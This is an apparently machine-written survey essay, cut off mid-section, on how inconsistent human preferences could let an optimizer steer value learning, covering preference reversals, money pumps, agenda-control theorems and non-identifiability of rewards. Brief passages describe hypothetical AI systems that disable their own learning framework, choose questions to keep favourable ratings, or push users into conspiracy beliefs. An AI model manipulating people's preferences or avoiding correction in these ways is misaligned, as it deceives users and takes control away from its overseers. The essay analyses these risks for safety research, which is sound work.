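# Human preference inconsistency as an attack surface for value learning and extrapolation

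## Learning values from people whose preferences conflict

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their choices, statements or feedback, so that a machine can pursue it. It is one of the main ideas in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on human values. It assumes that people want something definite enough to infer, but their answers often shift with wording, order and context. The safety question is whether a capable optimizer, a system that searches for the actions or messages that score best on its objective, could use those shifts to steer value learning to any conclusion that suits the objective.

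*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a study in which Slovic and three colleagues asked people to choose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and also asked what each improvement was worth to them in cash. Although the options were the same in both questions, 41% of respondents chose the air but put the higher price on the computer. Suppose one of these respondents has an AI assistant with the budget for only one improvement. If the assistant goes by choices, it should buy the better air, and if it goes by prices, the computer upgrade. The respondent's answers don't show which the assistant should follow, so whoever builds it has to decide.

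Psychologists call this a preference reversal: a change in which of two options a person ranks higher when only the way of asking changes.

### What consistency requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". A person's preferences must meet several conditions to fit into one stable ranking, and three of them matter here.

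Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A stamp collector violates it if she prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she would pay ten cents for each swap, she could trade C for B, B for A, and A for C indefinitely, losing thirty cents each time she gets back to C.

Independence of framing requires that a person's ranking of options stay the same when only the frame changes. A frame is any feature of how someone presents a choice, such as wording or order, that doesn't change the options themselves. A patient who accepts a treatment with a 90% survival rate but refuses the same treatment when the doctor mentions a 10% mortality rate violates this condition. Slovic divides the condition into two parts: the ranking should not depend on the description of the options or on the method of asking. The air and computer answers violate the second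 part.

Stability over time requires that a person's ranking of options not change merely because time passes. Someone might prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. Fifty days later she faces today's choice again and, if she is still as impatient, takes one apple instead of waiting for two as she had planned.

Preference inconsistency is a pattern of choices or judgements that no single stable ranking of the options can produce. A preference that changes because a belief changed is not inconsistent in this sense. For example, a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities, and stops preferring it when she stops believing that, has been consistent. An optimizer that controls what people hear can therefore change their preferences, by changing their beliefs, without making them inconsistent.

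Inconsistent answers may also mean that people had no settled preference before they were asked. Slovic opens with a passage in which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compare three views of value to three baseball umpires. On one view, values exist like body temperature, and people report them with some error. On another, people know their values as they know the multiplication table. On the third, which Slovic thinks best fits the evidence, people commonly construct a preference in the course of answering. If Slovic is right, whoever asks the question helps construct the preference, so a value learner often cannot treat the answer as an imperfect measurement of a value that already existed.

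### How a machine might learn values

Writing values down directly is hard because designers can't anticipate every harmful way to reach a goal. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a very capable machine with the task of curing cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Designers could forbid each harmful method as they think of it, but the machine would then use the closest one they had missed. Soares compares the problem to recognizing cats in video, where nobody can write the rule but engineers can train a recognizer on labelled examples. A value learner might likewise train on outcomes that people have labelled good or bad, or it might build a model of its operator and infer the operator's preferences from that model.

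The version in wide use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a language model's responses, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method assumes each rater has a preference and that the rating task captures it. Alignment work outside RLHF also equates values with preferences, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this approach as dominant in both the theory and the practice of alignment.

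Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes or actions to represent what an agent values. For example, an algorithm might watch someone drive and look for a reward function that makes that person's policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, the best one available. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions fit even optimal behaviour. The respondents' answers aren't optimal under any fixed ranking of clean air and computers, so an algorithm that learns from them also needs an account of how people fall short.

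An extrapolation procedure is meant to estimate what a person would want with more knowledge, better reasoning or further reflection, rather than what they want now. Philosophers had this idea for their own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Arneson's account of "ideally considered preferences", the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI's goal, applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. The encyclopedia also notes that there seems to be no easy way to get from someone's actual preferences and circumstances to the ideal ones.

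More data may not help with any of this. *What is ambitious value learning?* treats value learning as a way to define the behaviour people would want from an AI, and for that purpose allows infinite computing power and unlimited questions to a human. An assistant with those resources could ask our respondent the choosing question and the pricing question a thousand times each, and become very confident of two incompatible answers.

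### Evidence, inference and reflection

An optimizer can attack such a procedure through the evidence a person supplies, the inference drawn from it, or the reflection meant to correct it.

An optimizer that chooses how to ask people about their preferences can manipulate the evidence it gets wherever their answers depend on how they are asked. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such dependence in two existing datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the AI greets them back, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, annotators scored how harmful prompts were. One of them gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

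Those are extremes. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, annotators' two answers were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since there were only three pairs and their equivalence is debatable, but these shifts occurred without anyone trying to cause them.

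Inferring a person's values from their answers requires a planner, the part of the model that turns a reward function into a policy, biases included. In the air and computer case, people choose cleaner air over a computer but put a higher price on the computer. One model could assume that they value the air more but are misled by the familiar price tags on computers when they name a sum. Another could assume that they value the computer more but pick the nobler-sounding option when they choose. Both models fit the data exactly but imply different values. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) attributes most reversals to the same kind of failure as in the air and computer case, especially "overpricing" of long-shot bets, but Slovic cautions that this label doesn't make the choice the true preference and the price the mistake.

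A designer cannot choose between planners from behaviour alone, and also needs a normative assumption about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example of a single recorded choice, which might express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence the AI's later outputs, and the record would look the same in every case. A wrong assumption can be dangerous. According to the forum essay *New year, new research agenda post*, if designers model people as impossible to manipulate, an AI that maximizes what people seem to want will be extremely manipulative, because under that model people's high ratings show that they love being deceived.

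Even data cleaning involves such an assumption. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators may be the better guide, but someone who wanted stricter verdicts could get them by arguing that inconsistent annotators should be removed.

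Designers turn to reflection to repair errors of both kinds. The usual test is reflective endorsement, which treats a person's approval of a value or conclusion after considering it as a sign that it is really their own. But even full information has to be presented in some wording and some order. Slovic discusses the philosopher MacLean's work on informed consent, where a doctor who explains the options to a patient also helps construct the patient's preference, and has to do so without dominating. A machine that guides someone's reflection is in the doctor's position. If the process is path dependent, meaning that its result depends on the order of its steps as well as its starting point, then whoever sets the order influences the result. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat every act of eliciting a preference as an intervention in how the preference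 forms.

### Steering with and without an attacker

Steering here means choosing which questions, information or experiences a person meets, and in what order, to move the result towards a target. An AI might do this on purpose. Soares describes a system that currently gives a high rating to a world full of cheap animatronics mimicking happy people. The system predicts that further training data would lower that rating, and it can take an action that removes its own learning framework. Its current ratings give it no reason to avoid that action. A subtler system could keep the framework and ask only questions whose answers leave the rating high.

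A system can steer people's preferences without a plan of that sort. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a system that can either expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two exposures and +100 after three, so over any horizon longer than two steps its best policy is to convert him and keep exposing him. The system steers Bob because doing so scores well, even though nobody designed it to create conspiracy theorists. This seems to me the more likely route to trouble for recommender systems trained on clicks.

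Some procedures are ambiguous even without an attacker. In Carroll and colleagues' other example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food, and it is unclear which request the assistant should obey. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. They compare eight ways to define alignment in such situations and find flaws in all of them. Some lead to influence that people may not want, and others are so cautious that in many settings the only acceptable action is to do nothing. The right answer can't be determined from the mathematics alone because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, a different story with the same formal structure as Bob's can make the influence look desirable.

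Catching every scheming optimizer would leave Alice's problem exactly where it was.

### How strong is the claim?

The claim that an optimizer can exploit conflicting preferences has a weak, a moderate and a strong version, and evidence for a weaker version is easy to mistake for evidence for a stronger one.

- The strong claim is that any conclusion is reachable. For every set of values, some sequence of steering moves gets the procedure to output it, so that a lover of clean air could end up endorsing smog.
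- The middle claim is that many conclusions are reachable, including some the person would have rejected at the outset, while others stay out of reach.
- The weak claim is that only those conclusions are reachable that the person was already torn between, such as the air and the computer.

The strong claim depends on what the optimizer is allowed to do. If it can drug people or operate on their brains, the claim is probably true but not very interesting. The version worth testing limits the optimizer to what a conversation, a survey or a feed can contain.

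The encyclopedia's account of gaps in preferences helps to show where the disagreement lies. Some gaps have a unique resolution that the person would find with more knowledge or thought. Others have several possible resolutions, and nothing about the person determines which one she will reach. A few may have none, as when someone cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of a friend. If a gap has a unique resolution, steering the person away from it produces an error that honest reflection could in principle catch. If it has several, the weak claim is close to true by definition. The middle and strong claims also require the optimizer to shift preferences that the person already holds.

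Warren Quinn's thought experiment of the self-torturer suggests how that might go. The self-torturer wears a device with 1,001 settings. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, for a barely noticeable increase in pain and $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Every step looks worth taking, yet he ends up in such pain that he would gladly give back the money to return to zero. Whether ordinary persuasion can lead someone through a series of steps like these is an empirical question. The evidence on how choosing changes preferences is easier to reconcile with the weak claim. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice shifts later preferences most often when the initial ones were weak or uncertain.

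But "weak or uncertain" may describe quite different cases. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. These people had no settled view, rather than being torn between two. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many rating tasks probably do measure stable preferences, particularly when the responses clearly differ in quality.

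A theorem can establish what is reachable in every case inside a model, but not whether people fit the model. Even the stamp collector's ruin depends on the assumption that she will always pay some further sum for the next swap, however much she has already paid. A philosophical argument such as Spizzirri's can show that more data of the same kind won't close a gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is in practice. Experiments do measure size, but typically by moving people between two options that the experimenter picked, which supports the weak claim and gives little evidence about the strong one. They can more easily provide evidence against the strong claim, by finding preferences that hold up under every frame tried, or conditions under which inconsistency disappears. (Slovic reports that economists did finally eliminate reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties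 for inconsistency.) Deployed systems add real stakes and long exposure, but make causes much harder to identify. If a user watches more conspiracy videos after a year with a recommender, it may have changed what he likes or just become better at finding what he liked all along.

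## Theorems on exploiting cyclic preferences

A money pump is a series of swaps that each look like an improvement to the person making them but together leave her with what she started with and less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example set in a university in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank means only a slightly lower salary, but she prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. She pays the dean a $20 bribe for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, and ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

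More generally, suppose a person's preferences form a cycle of n options. She has a maximum price for each swap around the cycle, and the exploiter charges a fee f below the lowest of these. After k rounds she has lost k × n × f. As with the stamp collector, this requires her to keep paying however much she has lost. It also requires her to judge each offer by itself.

The people who chose clean air over a computer but put a higher price on the computer also have cyclic preferences, if they would trade at their stated prices. If one of them prices the computer at $100 and the clean air at $80, an exploiter could sell her the computer for $100, swap it for the clean air, and buy the clean air back for $80, leaving her with $20 less than she started with.

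### Where a sequence of offers can lead

A steerer may care less about fees than about where the person ends up. Her preferences can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each option and an arrow from each option to every option she prefers to it. If she judges each offer by itself, she accepts a swap exactly when an arrow leads from the option she has to the one she is offered. So a sequence of offers can take her from X to Y exactly when a path of arrows leads from X to Y. With n options, the shortest such path has at most n − 1 arrows.

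If her preferences are transitive, a single arrow connects the start of every path to its end, so a steerer can bring her only to options that she would have accepted in a single offer at the start. If her preferences contain a cycle, a series of offers can bring her to an option that she would have rejected at the start.

A tenant is choosing between four flats. She compares each pair on rent, location and size, and prefers the flat that is better on at least two of the three.

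| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | B | C | A | D |
| Location | A | D | B | C |
| Size | C | A | D | B |

She lives in A, and a letting agent earns the highest commission on D. She would refuse D if he offered it first, because it is more expensive, worse located and smaller than A. So he offers C, which is cheaper and larger than A, and she takes it. Then he offers B, which is cheaper and better located than C. Finally he offers D, which is better located and larger than B. She has accepted three swaps, each an improvement by her own rule, and now has a flat that is worse than A on every criterion, although the agent never lied to her or charged her a fee.

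The strong claim that steering can reach any conclusion means that a path leads from every option to every other. This is true for this tenant and these flats, because the arrows run from A to C, C to B, B to D and D back to A. If a value learner took her final flat as evidence of what she wanted, the agent could control what it learned.

Some people do choose like the tenant. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) reported an experiment in which students chose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The partners' rankings on those qualities formed a cycle, like the rankings of flats A, B and C, and some of the students' choices formed a cycle too. May argued that in many economic situations no utility function, which assigns a number to each option, can represent people's preferences even approximately.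 Researchers still disagree about how common cyclic preferences are. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) found that cycles can be the most common pattern over lotteries designed to produce them, while *Transitive Mate Preferences* (Wang, He and He) found that transitive models fitted choices between romantic partners better.

The tenant's preferences form a cycle because she counts criteria instead of weighing them. If she scored each flat on rent, location and size and ranked the flats by their total scores, there would be no cycle. She might still weigh the criteria badly, but the agent couldn't lead her from A to D with honest offers.

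### Whether one cycle infects everything

In classical logic, any statement can be proved from a single contradiction. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has suggested that incoherent evaluation may similarly justify any evaluation, though she acknowledged that the incoherence might sometimes stay within one region. If it always spread, the strong claim would follow from a single cycle.

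This is easy to check on the graph. Suppose we add a damp cellar, E, that is worse than all four flats on every criterion. No arrow leads from any flat to E, so no sequence of offers can get the tenant into the cellar. If we also add a flat, F, that is better than all the others on every criterion, every other option has an arrow to F and no arrow leads out of it. Once someone offers her F, she will take it and refuse every later offer.

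An option outside a cycle joins it only if there is a path from the cycle to that option and a path back. Flats A, B and C already form a cycle, and D joins it because the tenant prefers D to B and A to D. Voting theorists call the resulting set the top cycle, which Miller (2014) defines in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* as the smallest set of options in which every member beats everything outside the set. If there are no ties, a steerer can bring the person from any starting point to any member of the top cycle, but can't get her out again. Before F appears, the tenant's top cycle is A, B, C and D.

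If a person has cyclic preferences over flats, an exploiter can use them to lead her only to options she can trade for flats. The cycle doesn't let anyone change her opinion about prisons, for example, because a letting agent can't offer her a better kitchen in exchange for a harsher view of sentencing.

Money makes it much easier for a cycle to spread, because anything with a price can become part of it. In Grace's example, someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If she accepts swaps between things she considers equal, a trader can repeatedly buy an apple from her for $1 and sell it back for $2. If she also considers a loaf of bread equal to $2, he can get her to give up a loaf for one apple, or for nothing if he adds more rounds of apple trades. But this requires her to keep both exchange rates however rich or poor she becomes, and most people would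 notice that they were losing money.

The comparison with logic fails in another respect, because a logician can derive new statements from a contradiction, but an exploiter may have no way to derive new preferences from inconsistent ones. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, notes that an incoherent agent's preferences may amount to rules such as "given X and Y, choose X", which needn't imply anything about X and Z. The exploiter then has to find actual swaps that the person will accept.

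Grace also guesses that agents who repair their own incoherence usually end up near where they started. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones would more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. This guess concerns an agent that nobody is steering. An optimizer guiding the repair could perhaps push the value to ten or fifteen, which would support the weak claim that people can end up only where they were already torn.

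### McKelvey's theorem

A result from the study of voting shows how far cycles can spread. Suppose five councillors have to decide how much to spend on parks and on roads. Each has an ideal pair of sums, which is a point on a plane, and prefers whichever of two proposals is closer to it. One official decides what they vote on. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proves that, unless some proposal is unbeatable, the official can lead the council from any point on the plane to any other through a series of majority votes.

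Unbeatable proposals are rare. Miller explains that with an odd number of councillors, a proposal is generally unbeatable only if it is one councillor's ideal point and the others can be paired so that the two ideal points in each pair lie on a line through the proposal, on opposite sides of it.

Miller's proof sketch uses median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. It marks the rough centre of opinion, and its radius r measures how far the council is from having an unbeatable proposal.

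1. Wherever the current policy is, some median line has both that policy and the yolk's centre on the same side. Reflect the policy across that line. A point just short of the reflection is closer to every councillor on or beyond the line, and they are a majority, so it wins. It is also further from the centre than the old policy.
2. Repeat this until the policy is more than 2r further from the centre than the official's target.
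3. Put the target to the vote. Any policy beats every policy that lies more than 2r further out than itself, so the target wins.

In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey made much weaker assumptions. People's preferences only have to be continuous, and no two people can have the same preferences locally. The official can then lead the council to virtually any point, including one that everybody likes less than the starting point, just as the tenant ended up in flat D.

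But the official needs favourable conditions. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that he must know every councillor's preferences, and that councillors must let even the tiniest differences decide their votes. They must also vote sincerely, which they more or less have to do if he reveals each proposal only after the previous vote. And he must be free to choose the number of proposals, their order and the distance between them.

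Feld and colleagues show that k votes can move the policy at most 2kr further from the centre. Getting close to this limit takes proposals that swing back and forth across the plane, more widely each time, so restricting how far a proposal can be from the current policy greatly slows the outward movement. Suppose r, the radius of the yolk, is 1 and a rule forbids proposals more than 6 units from the current policy. From a distance of 10, the official can push the policy out to only about 10.6 in one vote, and from 30 to only about 30.2. By contrast, two votes are always enough to move it towards the centre.

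The theorem applies to a single person only by analogy, because someone with one ideal point who always prefers the closer option has a consistent ranking. *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* (Feld and Grofman, 1990) models a person as having several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, and choosing whatever most of them favour. Such a person has something like a yolk, with radius r. She always prefers the option closer to its centre if the two options' distances from the centre differ by more than 2r. Feld and Grofman expect r to be small, so that her preferences cycle mainly among options of similar merit.

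Despite that limit on single choices, a series of swaps can still take her far from where she started. The geometry is the same as the council's, so McKelvey's construction still works as long as r is greater than zero. If she starts at the centre, reaching an option 100r away takes at least 50 swaps, which an assistant making one suggestion a day could fit into two months. However, she would have to be very forgetful, because the suggestions would swing from one extreme to the other. She would also have to keep counting perspectives without ever asking how much each one matters. A person can often weigh perspectives in this way, although a council can't do so by majority vote.

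### Looking ahead

The tenant could also protect herself by thinking ahead. Suppose the agent has to announce his three offers in advance, and a refusal ends the bargaining. She reasons backwards from the last offer. If she held B, she would accept D, so accepting B means ending up with D. Since she prefers C to D, she would refuse B and keep C. She therefore accepts C at the start and then stops, in a flat she prefers to her old one. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the ordinary money pump in the same way.

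Gustafsson answers with a different arrangement, the Upfront Money Pump, which also works on the tenant. The agent now starts by offering her D. If she refuses, he will offer B, and if she refuses that, he will offer C. Accepting any offer ends the bargaining, and if she refuses them all she keeps A. At the last offer she would take C over A. At the offer before that she would take B, because she prefers it to C. Refusing D therefore means ending up with B, and since she prefers D to B, she accepts D at once. She knew every offer in advance and could have kept A, but she swapped it for a flat that is worse in every way. Gustafsson's own version replaces D with A minus a small payment, and he extends the scheme until the victim pays more than $1,000,000 for something she could have kept for free.

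Foresight helps the councillors more than it helps the tenant. Feld and colleagues describe an earlier result for agendas that the official must announce in advance, in which the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. If the councillors know one another's preferences and think ahead, he can't lead them to any option that the status quo "covers", meaning that the status quo beats the option and everything the option beats. A covers D, so a far-sighted council that started at A would never end up with D under that procedure. The tenant ends up with D because her bargaining with the agent ends as soon as she accepts an offer. The protection foresight gives therefore depends on who designs the procedure.

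Gustafsson aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and he says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that they are likely to have bad effects. He requires that the victim know the whole scheme in advance, since losing to someone better informed needn't be a sign of irrationality. For safety, the likely effects matter more than whether the preferences are irrational. A capable optimizer may well know more than the person it deals with, so the ordinary money pump, which Gustafsson finds unconvincing as an argument about rationality, is probably the more realistic threat.

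### Refusing to trade

Gustafsson considers and rejects six versions of the reply that the tenant could decide to stay in A and turn down every offer. If she refuses C at the last offer although she prefers it to A, she chooses against her own preference. If she changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A, she concedes that the original ones were a problem. If she refuses because she cares about sticking to her plan or about not having been exploited, he argues that by the last offer those concerns are about sunk costs.

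These objections concern whether refusing is rational, and refusing may still work as a defence, because nobody can move a tenant who never accepts an offer. But she would also turn down F, the flat that is better than all the others on every criterion. And an assistant that learned from her refusals would conclude that A was her favourite, when she had only stayed where she was, so whoever placed her in A would have determined what the assistant learned.

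### Gaps in preferences

Money pumps are also used in a common argument that advanced AI systems will come to maximize expected utility, because any other agent would pursue strategies that leave it worse off with no benefit in return. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows other agents would pursue such strategies. The theorems usually cited show that an agent maximizes expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, and money-pump arguments for those axioms need further assumptions that may be false.

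Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Suppose someone can choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album. If she still prefers neither with the extra dollar, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. The graph has no arrow between the egg and the album in either direction.

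A gap can still cost her money. She might swap the egg for the album and then pay a dollar to swap back, since she has no preference in either choice. But nothing forces her to accept either swap, whereas a cyclic chooser who judges each offer by itself has to accept. Gustafsson considers such schemes implausible ways to exploit someone, because the exploiter may end up having merely traded an album for an egg. This objection is weaker if the exploiter can easily repeat offers. If she accepts at random half the time, each swap takes two offers on average, so she loses a dollar after about four offers.

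Thornley proposes a rule that stops this: never choose an option that you like strictly less than one you turned down earlier. Having given up the egg, she would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. If she knows what offers are coming, thinks ahead and has transitive strict preferences, the rule never makes her act against a preference. Suppose it did. She has given up A and must choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because she prefers A to B, so she has to take C, although she prefers B to C. By transitivity, she also prefers A to C. Both remaining options are worse than A, so she would have foreseen this and kept A.

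Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump also targets incomplete preferences. The victim pays a small sum upfront to avoid the risk of a larger loss later. The scheme relies on the principle that only options still available should affect a choice. Thornley's rule violates this principle by letting rejected options count, so a person who follows it can refuse the initial payment. It is hard to settle whether violating the principle is rational, but the rule lets someone avoid exploitation with little sacrifice.

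The rule has a greater drawback for someone with cyclic preferences. After the tenant has swapped A for C, the rule forbids her from taking B, because she prefers A to B. This keeps her out of D, but she has to refuse B even though she prefers it to C. Real people may face both problems at once. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, reports incomplete and non-transitive preferences together in its data and notes that nobody has yet built and tested a model of the standard kind that allows for both.

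## Theorems on inferring values from irrational behaviour

The letting agent could lead the tenant around a cycle of flats but never into the damp cellar, because the tenant refused it every time. A machine that only watches her choices could still conclude that she wants to live there, but it would have to assume that she always chooses the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't rule out such readings. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and the planner p turns R into the policy π. An observer sees only π. They assume the best case for the observer, in which it already knows what the person would do in every situation and further observation would add nothing.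 A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, and the question is how far that equation narrows down R.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Knowing only the policy π doesn't narrow down the reward function R at all, because for any R and any π, some planner maps R to π. One such planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

Suppose Nora takes a slice of cake whenever someone offers her one. At least three pairs fit her behaviour, and an assistant designed to please her would act differently depending on which pair it assumed.

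| Planner | Reward function | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for taking cake, 0 for declining | Orders more cake |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for taking cake, 0 for declining | Keeps cake away from her |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

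Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate, and the same construction works for any policy. The rational version gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational version reverses the sign of the rewards and makes the planner pick the worst action. The indifferent version ignores rewards. Since all three make the same predictions, watching the person eat more cake can't show which is correct.

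Changing Nora's environment wouldn't help either, although it does help with the milder problem that many reward functions fit even optimal behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to solve this problem, and presents a method for choosing the most informative ones. But it assumes that the person is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. Its guarantees weaken in proportion to how far she falls short of that, so they are weakest for an anti-rational Nora.

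Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much harm a wrong guess could do. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would have. They apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

This is because every reward function R has an opposite, −R. Suppose the assistant decides on each of ten days whether to bring Nora cake, and each slice is worth +1 to her if she loves cake and −1 if she hates it. If the assistant brings cake on k days, its regret is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. These add up to 10, which is the worst possible regret in either case, so one of them must be at least 5. The assistant minimises its worst-case regret by bringing cake on five days, which gives a regret of 5 either way. For any R,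 the regret under R plus the regret under −R equals the gap between the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under R.

A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS objected in the published reviews (2018) that this bound added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the paper's main new contribution.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

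The anti-rational explanation of Nora's behaviour is about as simple as any that fits, if complexity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object (its Kolmogorov complexity). Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, is the usual answer to a theorem like this. By this measure, it gives little reason to reject the anti-rational explanation, even though few people would take that explanation seriously.

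1. Any compatible pair yields the policy, because a computer can simply run the planner on the reward function. So no compatible pair has a program much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. The policy yields each degenerate pair with a few more lines of code, such as "reward whatever the policy does, then pick the action with the highest reward". So the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit.
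3. Any pair (p, R), including the true one, has a twin (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as its opposite. The two minus signs cancel out, so the twin behaves identically, and adding them hardly lengthens the program.

A preference for short programs therefore can't be used to distinguish a reasonable account of someone's values from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalizing slow programs, and sketch a proof that this doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either, at least if the planner can read the reward function's code.

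The argument's strength depends on what "much shorter" and "a few more lines" mean, and both depend on a constant, c, that varies with the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character 0 could stand for the true pair while every other pair needed an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps above add at most c to a program's length, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft objected that if c is large, being "among the simplest" means little, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length.

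Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case Occam's razor would favour a wrong answer. They support this conjecture with examples rather than a proof. A faithful planner has to describe human error in great detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains those facts about behaviour, so the conjecture also requires that separating value from error take extra information. They argue that it does, because people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational. This is plausible, but an attacker doesn't need it to be true, because the third step already leaves open whether people want what they pursue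 or its opposite.

Physics has a similar ambiguity. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, but they could also "explain" them with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. This doesn't stop physics from being useful, so the argument might seem to prove too much. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, suggests why preferences are different. An engineer could safely use a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, because all its predictions are the same as Einstein's. Two accounts of Nora's values can also make identical predictions about her behaviour, but a machine that acts on the wrong one will take away her cake.

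### Choosing the errors means choosing the values

The strong claim, that an optimizer can reach any conclusion, is therefore true of a value learner with no restrictions on its planner. If the optimizer can choose the planner, it can infer any values from any record of behaviour without steering the person.

A comment on the follow-up essay gives two examples of how this might look reasonable. An AI could infer that someone who drinks coffee every morning doesn't really want it, and drinks it only because of some limitation or mistake. It could also infer that people want heroin, because those who try it act as if they want more, and that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it. Both inferences fit what people do, so the values the AI learns depend on who decides which behaviour is irrational.

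Developers would presumably rule out the least plausible planners, but many would remain. Suppose everyone agrees that Nora got at least 90 of her last 100 decisions right, each of them between two options. This excludes the anti-rational Nora, who wants the opposite of everything she chooses, but it doesn't settle which decisions were mistakes, and there are more than 17 trillion ways to pick ten out of 100. If ten of them were trips to the gym, someone who wanted the machine to infer that she dislikes exercise could attribute all ten to social pressure. So the middle claim, that many unwelcome conclusions are reachable, can still hold under a mild assumption about human competence.

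If Nora says which decisions she regards as mistakes, her answer is also behaviour that the planner has to account for. It may also depend on who is asking. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational response to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. An optimizer that chose which arguments Nora heard could influence which of her decisions she regarded as mistakes.

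### When the model of error is only slightly wrong

In practice, designers usually fix the planner in advance. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the most common assumptions are that people are optimal, are Boltzmann-rational, or maximize causal entropy. The last is similar to Boltzmann rationality but adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour.

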